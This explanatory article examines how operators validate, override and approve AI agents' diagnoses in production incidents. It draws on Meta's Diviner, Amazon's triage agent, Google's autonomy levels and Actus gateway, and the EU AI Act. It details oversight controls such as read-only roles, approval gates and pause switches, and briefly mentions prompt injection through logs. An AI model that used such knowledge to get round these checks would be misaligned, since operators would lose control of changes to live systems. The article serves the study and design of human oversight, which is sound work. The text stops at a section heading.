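# Human override and validation of AI agents' diagnoses in live infrastructure incidents

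## How an incident is handled and where an operator can correct an agent

An incident is any event that interrupts an online service or makes it worse for its users. Companies that run large services keep an engineer on call, the operator, to deal with incidents. Operators traditionally investigated by hand, reading records from the failing machines, guessing at a cause and testing the guess. In the early 2020s companies began to hand part of that work to language models, and then to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses a query, reads the result and chooses the next one. An agent produces a diagnosis, which states a cause and the evidence for it, and often proposes a repair. The diagnosis is frequently wrong or incomplete. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta runs on several thousand alerts a month, which found the exact cause in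 45 per cent of the scored cases. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's work before anyone acts on it, usually while customers are waiting.

### From alarm to review

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) divides an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Detection usually starts with an alert from a monitoring program, but sometimes with a customer's complaint. Google's *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) advises teams to set alerts on symptoms that users feel rather than on a system's internal behaviour. An operator who receives such an alert learns that something is slow or broken, but very little about why. In triage, the operator judges how bad the problem is and how far it could spread, and decides whom to call. Diagnosis is the search for a cause. Mitigation is any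 action that stops the harm, whether or not it repairs the cause, such as undoing a release or moving traffic to healthy machines. Afterwards the team writes a review, called a postmortem. At Google this review is "blameless", meaning that the team looks for faults in systems, procedures and training rather than in individuals.

Real incidents do not follow this order. In *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, Chan and Cooper (2020) read the postmortems of 20 incidents and interviewed the first responders. They found that responders cycled through the stages repeatedly and always tried to "stop the bleeding" before looking for the root cause. In their model case, an engineer had traffic steered away from the failing locations before she searched the records for the line of code that was crashing the servers. She had the problem under control in less than 20 minutes.

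In an article produced by Google and the publisher O'Reilly, Jennifer Mace argues that teams should stop the harm first and leave full understanding for later. Mace wants teams to judge themselves by time to mitigate, which is the time until the harm stops. Some mitigations, such as returning to the previous release, work against many kinds of failure, so an operator can use them without fully understanding the outage. This approach means that the operator often has to decide on an action while the diagnosis is still open.

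### What an agent reads, and how

The evidence comes in four main kinds. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are lines of text that programs and machines write as events happen. A trace follows one user's request through all the services that handled it, and has the shape of a tree. Change records list what people or programs altered and when, including releases, configuration changes and experiments. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* notes that an application's code must emit metrics, logs and traces before anyone can query them. An agent likewise has to reason without any fact that nobody recorded, or that is stored in a system nobody connected it to.

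The agent in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) runs in a loop that is still the basic pattern. The model writes a "thought" about what it needs to find out, then picks an "action", which is one of a fixed set of tools plus the input for it, such as a database query. The software runs the tool and returns the output as an "observation", which the model reads before it writes the next thought. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a step limit, set at 20 in the paper. The recorded sequence of steps, called the trajectory, is a large part of what an operator can use to check the answer.

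Newer agents add bookkeeping to this loop. In Meta's system, a lead agent splits the investigation into questions and gives each to a separate worker. The software keeps a list of hypotheses, each marked supported, refuted or unresolved and linked to the observations behind it. Ghosh and colleagues also have the software sort query results by type. A valid query that finds no errors may count against a hypothesis, but a query that timed out is not treated as evidence, since the errors might well be there. Agents also draw on a wider range of sources. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the guide to an agent Amazon's cloud business sells, lists metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history.

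### An invented incident

Suppose that an online shop runs in two regions, east and west. At 14:07 on the last day of the month an alert fires because checkout requests in the west have become slow. Twelve minutes later an agent files this report:

| Field | Agent's report, 14:19 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Release 412 of the checkout service is slowing checkout in the west. |
| Evidence | Release 412 reached the west servers at 13:52. Checkout times rose from under 1 second to over 6 seconds from 14:00. The release changes how checkout retries payments. |
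| Confidence | High |
| Rejected alternatives | Surge in traffic: request numbers are normal. Overloaded database: its processors are only 35 per cent busy. |
| Proposed action | Return the west servers to release 411. |

The report is decent, and every line under "evidence" is true. But the operator remembers that the team installed release 412 everywhere with the new code switched off, and has so far switched it on only in the east. She checks the switch for the west, and it is still off. The agent had access to the deployment record but not to the switches.

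She then looks at the database connections. Checkout servers share a pool of 200 open connections to the database, and when all of them are busy, new requests have to wait. All 200 have been busy since 14:01. A month-end stock report, which runs on the same servers every hour from 14:00, is holding most of them. The requests are queuing before they reach the database, which also explains the idle processors that led the agent to rule the database out.

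In those few minutes the operator can do five things to the agent's work, and products often use one button for several of them.

An engineer who looks up the switch is validating the diagnosis, which means checking whether current evidence supports it. Validation doesn't change the agent's report, and it can take a lot of time. Roy and colleagues observe that when a model guesses the right outcome without running the proper diagnostic steps, the engineer still has to run them to verify the guess. Links from each claim to its source make validation faster, but in this case the links all lead to accurate records, and the missing fact isn't in any of them.

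An operator can annotate the diagnosis by attaching a note to one of its steps, such as "412 is switched off in the west" on the deployment step. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes an agent at Google called AI Operator, which displays its steps so that the engineer on call can comment on each one. The claim about release 412 can stay in the report even with the operator's note beside it, and whether the note affects a later investigation depends on where the software stores it.

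An operator can redirect the investigation by telling the agent where to look next, for instance "find out what the slow requests are waiting for". She can do this on a hunch, before she has an answer. AI Operator accepts such directions. AWS reports that users can steer its agent in ordinary language at any point, and that a journal records how their input influenced the agent's reasoning.

In an override, the operator goes further and rejects the agent's conclusion or replaces it with another. For example, she may conclude that the cause is an exhausted connection pool and that release 412 had nothing to do with it. She is then responsible for the diagnosis, and she can be wrong too.

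An operator who approves an action is making a decision about the repair. Many systems enforce this approval with a gate, a technical block that holds the action until an authorised person accepts it. AWS promises that its Ops Agent will show the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and will run nothing until the user approves.

### Why approval and diagnosis come apart

An operator's approval of an action does not mean she has confirmed the diagnosis behind it. Suppose that, in the invented incident, the operator has not yet found the connection pool. Returning the west servers to release 411 removes code that nobody is using there, and she can reinstall that code in minutes. By Mace's reasoning, the rollback is sensible to try even if she doubts the diagnosis, so she approves it.

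The rollback then appears to work, because restarting the servers kills the stock report and frees the connections. Checkout recovers until the report starts again at 15:00. Anyone reading the records at 14:40 would find an agent's claim, a human approval and a recovery, all pointing to the wrong cause. Mace describes a similar case in which a team moves traffic off servers where a new release is causing errors, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next servers receive the release. She concludes that an operator still needs to know what kind of failure it is to use a generic mitigation.

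It is just as common for an agent to diagnose the problem correctly but propose a fix that is too risky. After the operator redirects it, the agent correctly reports that the pool is exhausted and proposes sending all western traffic to the east. But it is the busiest hour of the month and the eastern servers have little room, so the operator refuses and stops the stock report instead. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that in Google's own systems, taking a group of servers out of use may carry little risk on a normal day and a great deal during a regional peak.

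An action judged harmless can still do damage. Chan and Cooper describe an engineer who suspected that a service was running out of its resource quota and made a configuration change to add more. He misunderstood the tool, and the change removed a back-end server. Because he thought the change was safe, he did not watch it closely, and error rates rose elsewhere. So an operator at an approval gate needs to know what the action will do, and a well-argued diagnosis helps little with that.

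### What earlier systems left for people to check

The work began with models that could not look anything up. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. They trained models of the GPT-3 generation further on past incidents, a process called fine-tuning, and had them generate causes for 2,621 other incidents. The models received only the title and summary that someone had typed when the incident opened.

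The researchers then asked the owners of 50 recent incidents, who had resolved them, to judge the output, and 25 agreed. Each owner picked the best of five suggestions from each GPT model and scored it from 1 to 5. For root causes, the models' average scores ranged from 2.40 to 2.88 for correctness and from 3.08 to 3.80 for readability. One owner was impressed that a model had found a cause that the team had found only in the postmortem. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would make the investigation longer. About 70 per cent of the owners rated the models' usefulness at 3 or more.

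These scores overstate how useful the models would be during a live incident. The owners already knew the answer, and they had discarded four in five suggestions before scoring. An operator in the middle of an incident would have had a readable sentence with no evidence, and would still have had to do the whole investigation. Insufficient input remains a problem for newer models. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) reports that models working from incident reports still fabricate plausible causes. In one case, a model correctly identified file upload as the broken part but blamed a vague "backend service, API, or database" issue. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic.

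RCACopilot, a Microsoft system that Chen and colleagues built, supplied the missing evidence. For each type of alert, engineers wrote a "handler", a fixed series of queries that collects logs, metrics and traces. A language model summarised the results, compared them with up to five similar past incidents and either chose the category of the best match or marked the incident as unseen. One of their examples resembles the checkout case. The error messages reported an unknown host, and only the socket count showed that a single process held 14,923 of the 15,276 network sockets in use.

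The test used a year of incidents from Microsoft's email delivery service, with a quarter of the 653 held back for evaluation. On the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the system reached 0.766 when every incident counted equally and 0.533 when every category did. The gap suggests that it did much worse on rare causes. Experienced engineers reviewed the predicted category, now with the data in front of them. They still had to work out the specific fault within that category and keep the handlers up to date, since a handler that never queries the connection pool can't show that the pool is full.

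Roy and colleagues' agents work without the fixed list of queries. In a first test, with only incident reports and past incidents to search, the agent was right in 35 per cent of a sample of about 100 incidents, slightly behind the 39 per cent of a simpler method that gave the model ten similar incidents. But the agent made up facts in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the simpler method, and far more often answered that the evidence was insufficient. For a person who has to check the output, these advantages probably outweigh the slightly lower accuracy.

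They then gave the agent a Microsoft team's own databases and runbooks, the written procedures for known failures. On a simple incident, it reliably recognised a false alarm. When the alarm was real, the agent had to filter some rows out of a table and often failed, so engineers corrected that step. Where the instructions were spread over several documents, it managed one or two diagnostic steps before it hit the limit of 20. That agent ran on GPT-4, and current ones get much further. But operators still have a trajectory to check as well as a conclusion, and any query or reading of a result in it could be wrong.

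Meta built Diviner on the view that agents should investigate and operators should decide. Google's engineers treat operator approval as one stage on a scale of autonomy levels, and at the highest level agents diagnose and repair services without approval. A third view is that reviewing an agent's work gradually makes operators less skilled, because they lose the practice that made their reviews useful.

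## The view that agents should investigate and operators should decide

Under this arrangement, an agent may read a production system (the live system that serves customers) but cannot change it. The agent gathers evidence and proposes a cause. The operator validates the diagnosis, chooses a mitigation and carries it out. Meta and Amazon run agents roughly this way on real incidents.

### Why a false lead costs more than no lead

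Ghosh and colleagues base Meta's design on the premise that a plausible but false diagnosis does more harm than none. If the agent reaches no conclusion, the operator keeps searching, but a false cause can pull her away from a better line of inquiry and delay the mitigation. In the checkout incident, a report of "cause unknown" at 14:19 would have taken the operator a minute to read. If she had not happened to remember the switch, the report naming release 412 as the cause might have led her to call in the release's developers and set them to work on code that nobody was running.

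They think telling the model to be cautious doesn't solve this. They cite research showing that common training and testing methods can reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know", and that models can become less accurate when they re-examine their own reasoning without new evidence. Meta therefore puts many of its controls in ordinary code around the model, where the model's reasoning can't override them.

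Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs argues that AI agents should have read-only access because of the danger of letting them change systems. Salter (2026) published her remarks, made at an industry event on incidents, in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running). Long was tempted to make an exception for trivial, low-risk cases but decided against it, because any ability to change a system that is powerful enough to be useful is, in her view, probably powerful enough to be dangerous. She adds that incidents are already confusing without operators having to "unwind a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

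Long also thinks that an agent's output takes too long to check. Operators know from experience which colleagues to believe, so they can weigh a terse remark almost at once, while an AI's "wall of text" takes much longer to assess. She compares most AI to a colleague who is often wrong and never in doubt. These are an experienced practitioner's judgements, and she offers no measurements for them. Her point also applies to read-only agents, which can slow an operator down if their diagnoses take so long to check.

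### How Meta's agent investigates

Diviner works mainly on Meta's infrastructure for ranking and recommending content. A typical problem begins when servers suddenly reject requests and their processes keep crashing. The cause might be an upstream service, a burst of test traffic, a software change or a batch of requests in an incompatible format. Each possible cause requires different evidence and a different repair.

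When an alert triggers an investigation, the lead agent first establishes which services and regions are affected and when the trouble began. The surrounding software then searches for similar past incidents and for a workflow, an investigation plan that the service's engineers wrote for that class of incident. Both are only sources of ideas. A finding has to rest on evidence from the current incident, so the agent should not blame a release just because a release caused the last incident.

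The lead agent turns the workflow into a plan for the specific case. Each step includes a question, a target, a time window, the expected observation and a "skill", which is a set of written instructions for one diagnostic check. If Diviner were investigating the checkout incident, one step might be to check whether a release reached the western servers shortly before 14:00, and another to check whether requests were waiting for a database connection.

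The workers run the independent steps in parallel. Each one receives only the facts, the skill and the tools that its question needs. It returns structured observations but not its full transcript, so one worker's instructions and tool failures don't clutter another's context. The isolation probably also prevents a long argument for blaming release 412 from influencing a worker that is counting database connections, though Meta did not test for this.

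Every observation includes its source, scope and time range, and how the query ended. The software sorts these endings as follows, with examples from the checkout incident.

| How the query ended | What it can count for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It returned data | Possible evidence, after a check of its source and scope | All 200 database connections are busy |
| It ran properly and found nothing | Possible evidence against a hypothesis, within the servers and times it covered | No rise in failed payments in the west since 14:00 |
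| The request was invalid, or the service denied access | No evidence | The agent may not read the release switches |
| It timed out, or the service was overloaded or broken | No evidence | The count of busy connections never arrives |

After a failed query, Diviner has to leave the hypothesis unresolved and keep the failure in view.

As observations arrive, the lead agent adds steps, reorders them or drops those the evidence has contradicted. When it proposes a conclusion, a separate review agent checks the cited evidence, any conflicts and any tests still open. Claims that the record does not support go back into the plan as questions for another round, up to a fixed limit. If time runs out, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists its gaps. Even without naming a cause, this assessment can help the operator by identifying the subsystem most likely at fault, ruling out a cause or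 recommending the next test.

An operator can also step in before the agents finish. When she sends a message, the lead agent revises the plan from its latest saved state, and she can inspect the findings so far in the saved states. The final result links its claims to supporting evidence. Ghosh and colleagues say little about the screen where operators read all this, which is unfortunate because Long's complaint is largely about presentation.

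The operator handles mitigation. The software blocks workers from using tools known to change systems, and each underlying service then checks permissions again, because not every connected tool is read-only. Even read-only queries carry a risk, because agents send them much faster than people do and could overload the monitoring systems that operators need during an outage. Meta therefore limits how many workers run at once and how often they retry.

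All of this might still not have caught the mistake about release 412, because the evidence for it was accurate. If the agent had tried to read the release switches, the refusal would have shown up as a gap, but if it never tried, the review agent would have had nothing to object to. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an agent can still choose the wrong query or misread a valid result, and claim only that the record makes it possible to inspect such errors.

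### What Diviner's scores measure

Meta used a language model to score finished investigations against causes that engineers had reviewed, and experts checked a sample of the scores. Meta left out cases with no reliable answer.

Diviner identified the exact cause in 45 per cent of cases, which required it to identify the specific mechanism of the failure, not just restate the symptoms or name the broken component. In 60 per cent of cases it gave a useful direction, using current evidence to narrow the search towards the right subsystem or mechanism even if it missed the exact cause. Mean groundedness, a score for how well the agent's claims and revisions follow from the evidence it cites, was 80 per cent. This is an average over claims and steps, not the share of reports free of unsupported statements.

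The figures for exact cause and useful direction come from the same cases and add up to 105 per cent, so at least 5 per cent of cases must count towards both. The paper does not publish the overlap, but it is probably much larger, since an investigation that finds the exact cause will nearly always have pointed in the right direction. If every exact answer also counted as a useful direction, 15 per cent of cases yielded only a direction and 40 per cent yielded neither.

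Those remaining reports presumably included both honest partial assessments, which do the operator little harm, and reports that were confident but wrong. The argument for read-only agents depends on how common the latter are, but the published scores do not distinguish between the two.

Diviner's performance varied with the type of failure. It found the exact cause in 55 per cent of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, but in only 30 per cent of memory leaks and similar shortages, and 25 per cent of failures caused by experiments, in which a company switches a feature on for only some users. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to missing evidence. To diagnose a bad experiment, an agent needs a record of who received which version and when. The checkout agent also lacked evidence, because it could see that release 412 had arrived but not that it was switched off.

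Meta also ran a controlled comparison in which Anthropic's Claude worked on the same incidents with and without Diviner's surrounding software. With the software, the score for exact cause rose by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval, 3 to 20) and the average running time fell by 52 per cent. Groundedness was 3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The configuration that Meta uses daily scored 11 points higher on groundedness than plain Claude, but the study did not isolate which component made the difference. The software as a whole therefore helps the agent find causes, but the case that its evidence controls make the agent's claims better supported is weaker than one would expect from a design whose controls are largely about evidence.

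### Faster mitigation and its possible explanations

In groups of teams that had written their own skills and workflows, incidents handled with Diviner's help took about 52 per cent less time from detection to mitigation (confidence interval 45.7 to 57.9 per cent). That period covers investigation, coordination and recovery, and the result is separate from the identical figure for running time. Estimated engineering effort before mitigation was about 15 per cent lower (confidence interval 11.0 to 18.1 per cent).

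Meta did not assign incidents to Diviner at random, however. It counted an incident as assisted if the record showed a call to the agent, and it compared groups before and after their skills and workflows became available. A confidence interval in such a comparison accounts only for chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if Diviner did nothing and the assisted incidents were easier.

A team that writes down its diagnostic checks has probably thought hard about how its service fails, and may have better dashboards and quicker habits as a result, so it might have sped up without any agent. The mix of incidents may also have changed between the periods, or the team may have hired people. The comparison could also be biased against Diviner, because incidents that end within minutes leave little time to call the agent and so fall into the unassisted group. The paper itself lists adoption,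 incident mix, staffing and the quality of monitoring as possible influences.

Groups without their own skills and workflows saw a reduction of only 0 to 10 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues read this as a sign that the engineers' written knowledge matters. The difference counts against the idea that operators everywhere simply call Diviner for easy incidents, but it would fit equally well if the teams that wrote the skills were improving anyway. The comparison therefore makes a real benefit plausible but does not establish that its size is 52 per cent.

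One possible reason for the smaller fall in effort is that operators still have to validate what the agent tells them, even when it answers faster.

### Amazon's triage agent

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool, and one of its teams runs the service that sends users' requests to the underlying language models. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu, a developer on that team, describes how the team gave its alarm queue to an agent. The agent is the ordinary command-line version of Kiro with an instruction file, connections to logs and tickets, and 107 written playbooks. Its prompt includes only an index of the playbooks, and the agent opens the one that matches the alarm. A small program watches the queue and starts a new session for each ticket.

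The agent only reads data in 96.9 per cent of its tool calls. Amazon restricts its access through controls outside the model. Every unattended session defaults to a read-only role, which is a fixed set of permissions on the company's cloud accounts, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. The temporary credentials for those accounts last for one session and cover only the task that the agent declared at the start. An agent that misunderstood its instructions, or picked up a malicious line from a log, would still be denied most access.

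The article's main example began at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when an alarm reported that answers from one model were stalling halfway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had found that customers were affected, ruled out other explanations and recommended a next step, linking each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call had to read the diagnosis and reply with a sentence such as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug".

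With that sentence, the engineer approved an action and also chose which explanation to act on, because the diagnosis still allowed for either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity. Somarouthu doesn't report which it turned out to be, or when the answers stopped stalling. The case is good evidence that an agent can prepare a decision quickly in the middle of the night, but it does little to show that the decision was right.

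A case from the week before better shows what the agent adds. An alarm looked like a general shortage of capacity for a new model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 per cent came from two isolated groups of servers. It then checked each group's quotas and exposed a bug in a service the team depended on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done this, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

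In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 investigations unattended, taking a median of 13.6 minutes. The article gives no rate of correct diagnoses. Diviner is similarly fast, reaching a final conclusion in a median of about 15 minutes. In a more recent set of about 100 incidents, it produced a first useful hypothesis after 7 minutes.

Somarouthu rejects a single setting for autonomy, and the team writes a separate rule for each kind of action. In one week, the engineers told the agent to stop asking permission to draft code changes, because a person reviews every draft. That same week, they told it never to close a ticket or change its severity. These rules are weaker than the limits on credentials because they sit in the instruction file, where the model can misapply them, while a read-only role prevents changes regardless of what the model tries to do.

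The team also found that even an agent that changes nothing can spread false leads. An outdated line in a reference document ended up in several tickets before a person noticed. Somarouthu reports that confident half-answers caused the team more trouble than plainly wrong ones, and that requiring the agent to test and exclude competing explanations before stating a conclusion helped more than any model upgrade. The agent now puts a short post in the thread that other teams read and keeps the details in a work log, which partly addresses Long's objection about walls of text.

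### What European law requires

Meta and Amazon chose these limits themselves, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require some companies to build in human control. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a safe halt. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as diagnostic agents do. All of these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article does not require companies to show that their overseers actually catch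 errors.

Most incident agents will probably not count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's high-risk list covers "critical digital infrastructure", and the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities includes providers of cloud computing and data centres in that sector. But an AI system in a data centre is high-risk on this ground only if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Its preamble says that systems serving only purposes such as service efficiency, performance or automation do not have a safety function.

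The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not AI that manages trouble tickets. Diviner and Amazon's agent are much closer to the ticket system. An agent that controls a data centre's cooling or power would be harder to classify. The examples are based on draft guidelines from May 2026, which Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes as not binding, though regulators will probably use them as a benchmark.

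In one of the Commission's examples, a tool warns an electricity grid's control centre about coming outages. The Commission would not treat the tool as high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage. Those points are true, but Meta argues for caution because false advice can prolong an outage that has already begun. For most cloud services, the Act will leave companies to deal with that harm themselves.

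Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so the amending regulation postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. A system in use before then will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

### The cost of waiting for a person

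The obvious objection to read-only agents is that customers remain affected while the agent waits for a person to act. At 2:46 on that Sunday morning, Amazon's agent had a diagnosis and a recommendation, but nothing more could happen until an engineer woke up, read them and replied. An agent could apply a well-known, easily reversed repair in seconds.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that diagnosis often takes far longer than approval, so a fast investigation saves more time than waiting for approval adds. Meta now also starts Diviner on early warning signs, before the problem is serious enough to open an incident for operators. In matched incidents, the output then arrived about half an hour sooner at the median. In 40 per cent of cases, it was ready before an investigation triggered by the incident would have begun. The earlier start helps, but it only partly answers the objection,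 because an agent with permission to act would get the same head start and would not have to wait for approval.

A better answer is that a wrong change does more damage than a wrong report. It can make the outage worse and destroy evidence, as happened when restarting the checkout servers killed the stock report and made release 412 look like the cause. Operators can also stop the harm before anyone has a diagnosis, so an outage need not last as long as the agent's investigation.

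A rough calculation helps to show where this answer holds. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, *c* the chance that the operator catches the mistake, *W* the minutes of outage that the wrong action would add, and *D* the minutes lost by waiting for her. Waiting shortens outages on average when

*p* × *c* × *W* > *D*.

Suppose that three in ten of the agent's proposals are wrong, the operator catches half of the wrong ones, and each wrong one would add an hour to the incident if carried out. Waiting for her approval then saves 9 minutes on average, which is worth it if she replies in 5 minutes but not if she takes 15. For a familiar failure, where one proposal in twenty is wrong and a mistake adds 20 minutes, waiting saves half a minute, which is less than any operator needs to reply.

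Long would presumably dispute the last example. She claims that actions powerful enough to help rarely do so little harm when they are wrong, which means *W* is almost never small. Mace's generic mitigations are the best evidence against her, since teams return to the previous release because doing so is usually safe. Yet the engineer in Chan and Cooper's example also thought his change was safe. Read-only access therefore seems right when a failure is unfamiliar or an action is hard to reverse, and its advantage seems to shrink as failures become routine.

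The formula can't be filled in from the published figures. Diviner's 45 per cent is a rate of exact diagnoses, and an agent with the wrong cause may still propose a mitigation that works. Meta's time to mitigate includes the wait for a person, which Meta does not report separately. Neither company has published *c*, the rate at which its operators catch wrong diagnoses, and if it is close to zero, waiting for them achieves almost nothing.

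## The view that operator approval is a stage towards autonomous repair

Like Meta, Google's engineers worry that a wrong change to a live system can do great damage. In their May 2026 white paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues nevertheless treat human approval as a way to build trust in an agent, not as a permanent requirement for every repair. The agent starts by proposing repairs that a person accepts or refuses. Once it has proved reliable at one kind of repair, it makes repairs of that kind without approval.

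Their argument begins with the amount of code AI now writes. Engineering organisations are aiming for up to four times as many code changes, and Malesevic and Heiser (2026), two of the white paper's authors, point out in a companion post that more code brings more opportunities to introduce faults. If changes quadruple and the same share cause incidents, a team that had 10 incidents a week will have 40. Google wants to hold operating costs steady, so it cannot hire four times as many operators. The white paper also warns that overloaded reviewers tire and start "rubber-stamping". It therefore recommends that engineers move from handling each incident to setting limits on what agents may do and checking how well they perform, while still dealing with unfamiliar failures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially, a claim that defenders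 of the third view dispute.

The fourfold increase is a target, though, and the white paper gives no figures for how the number of incidents is changing. Better testing could reduce the share of changes that fail. The warning about rubber-stamping is about code review, but an operator who gets one approval request after another at night would probably feel the same temptation.

### Five levels of autonomy

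Google defines an agent's autonomy by which of five functions software has taken over from people. The functions are monitoring, investigating, approving a repair, carrying it out, and handling incidents that no single repair resolves.

| Level | Left to software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitoring | Investigation, approval, execution, multi-step incidents |
| L1, assisted | Monitoring, investigation | Approval, execution, multi-step incidents |
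| L2, partial | Monitoring, investigation, execution | Approval, multi-step incidents |
| L3, high | Monitoring, investigation, approval, execution | Multi-step incidents |
| L4, full | All five functions | None |

The white paper's table calls approval "Mitigate" and the handling of multi-step incidents "Self Direct", while its text calls them "Approval" and "Multi-Step Resolution". "Approval" is clearer, because at L2 a person approves the repair and software then carries it out, whereas the table seems to have a person mitigating while software acts. The table and text also differ on L0, where software does the monitoring according to the table but people do everything according to the text.

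Diviner and Amazon's triage agent belong at L1, since they investigate and leave the repair to people. At L3, the software itself decides whether to go ahead, but only for well-defined actions, and it often notifies a person. An L4 agent would manage an incident to the end, trying a second repair if the first failed and undoing one that made things worse.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that an agent is at L2 either because a safety check has failed or because people are still learning to trust the safeguards. They expect this learning phase to be short.

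### What an agent has to show before it acts alone

An agent can reach L1 once the tools exist and people use them. For L2, Google wants a safe way to carry out repairs and confidence that the agent proposes correct ones. The white paper calls the step from L2 to L3 critical because at L3 nobody reviews the repair in real time. To reach L3, the agent needs a sustained, statistically significant success rate on a specific kind of incident, with stricter proof where an unsupervised mistake would do more harm. To reach L4, it must be able to handle situations that no single predefined action resolves.

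Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades the reasoning and the choice of tools, while ordinary code scores the proposed repair against expert-verified answers. An agent that suggests a "rollback" gets credit only if it names the exact program and version.

The scoring uses precision, the share of the agent's proposals that are right, and recall, the share of all the repairs needed that it gets right. Suppose 100 incidents each need a repair, and an agent proposes repairs for 20 of them and is right about 19. Its precision is 95 per cent and its recall is 19 per cent. That agent might be a good candidate for L3 despite missing most incidents, because a person handles the ones it misses.

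The white paper doesn't give the pass mark or the number of cases an agent needs, but the number is probably large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent gets a particular repair wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, a team would need about 300 correct repairs in a row. A company of Google's size can collect that many for common failures, but nobody can for a failure that happens twice a year. So even if Google is right about routine incidents, operators may have to keep approving repairs for rare ones indefinitely.

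A good score also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In the checkout incident, rolling back to release 411 appeared to work. If the operator had confirmed it as the mitigation, an agent that proposed the same rollback would have scored full marks.

### A repair from alert to verification

Suppose AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, had handled the checkout incident. It would have run several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts had investigated similar incidents. As the steps appeared on her screen, the human operator would have written next to the deployment step that release 412 was switched off in the west. The agent would have used her note, found the exhausted connection pool and chosen to mitigate the incident by sending all western traffic to the east.

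AI Operator cannot make that change itself and has to send a request to Actus, a separate gateway that controls every change agents make to production. Google keeps the two apart so that the limits stay the same when the models change. Actus offers agents a filtered list of permitted tools, fills in the details of the request and turns it into an exact plan. It checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. It then does a dry run, which predicts the effect of the plan without changing anything. In this case, the dry run would predict that the eastern servers would run out of room.

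Actus also assesses the risk under current conditions, such as releases in progress, other incidents and the time of day. The agent asked to act alone, but this is the busiest hour of the month, so Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to the operator, who refuses. The agent then proposes pausing the stock report until the next morning. Actus finds little risk in that, and if Google had already cleared the agent for such repairs, the pause would go ahead without her approval.

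After the change, Actus polls the infrastructure to see whether the action succeeded, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert doesn't clear, the agent investigates again and looks for another mitigation. When it can't find a cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it gives the operator the whole history of its investigation. For larger emergencies, Google has a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

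By the rough calculation in the previous section, waiting for a person is worthwhile when the agent is often wrong or its mistakes do serious harm. Google's nightly tests address how often the agent is wrong, and the risk check in Actus addresses the harm. Relying on these checks is more selective than making every repair wait for approval.

It would still let some wrong repairs through. Rolling the western servers back to release 411 is easy to reverse and might well pass every check, because Actus tests whether an action is safe but cannot independently verify that it fixes the cause. The restart would clear the alert, AI Operator would finish its work, and the slowdown would return at 15:00. But in the earlier version of the story the operator approved that rollback, so removing her from the decision would have saved a few minutes and lost nothing.

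At the time of the white paper, AI Operator needed a person's approval for "critical operations" and acted alone on "minor incidents". Papapanagiotou and colleagues define neither term. Matt Zelesko, the head of Google's reliability engineers, is more cautious in the company's 2026 podcast *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*. He says that for mitigation "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and that Google allows agents only a fairly limited range of actions in production. He may be stating the general rule and omitting some small exceptions. Like Papapanagiotou and colleagues, he expects the arrangement to change, and he thinks engineers will be on call much less.

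Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, also describe human confirmation as important "at the moment". In their simulated outage, an agent recommends restarting a program. The operator reviews the plan, judges it solid and approves it, but the restart fails. The agent then finds that neighbouring programs are healthy, which suggests the fault is in this one, and traces the problem to a recent configuration change. The operator's approval added nothing to the diagnosis, though the review would have let him stop the restart if it had been dangerous.

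### What Google's time savings measure

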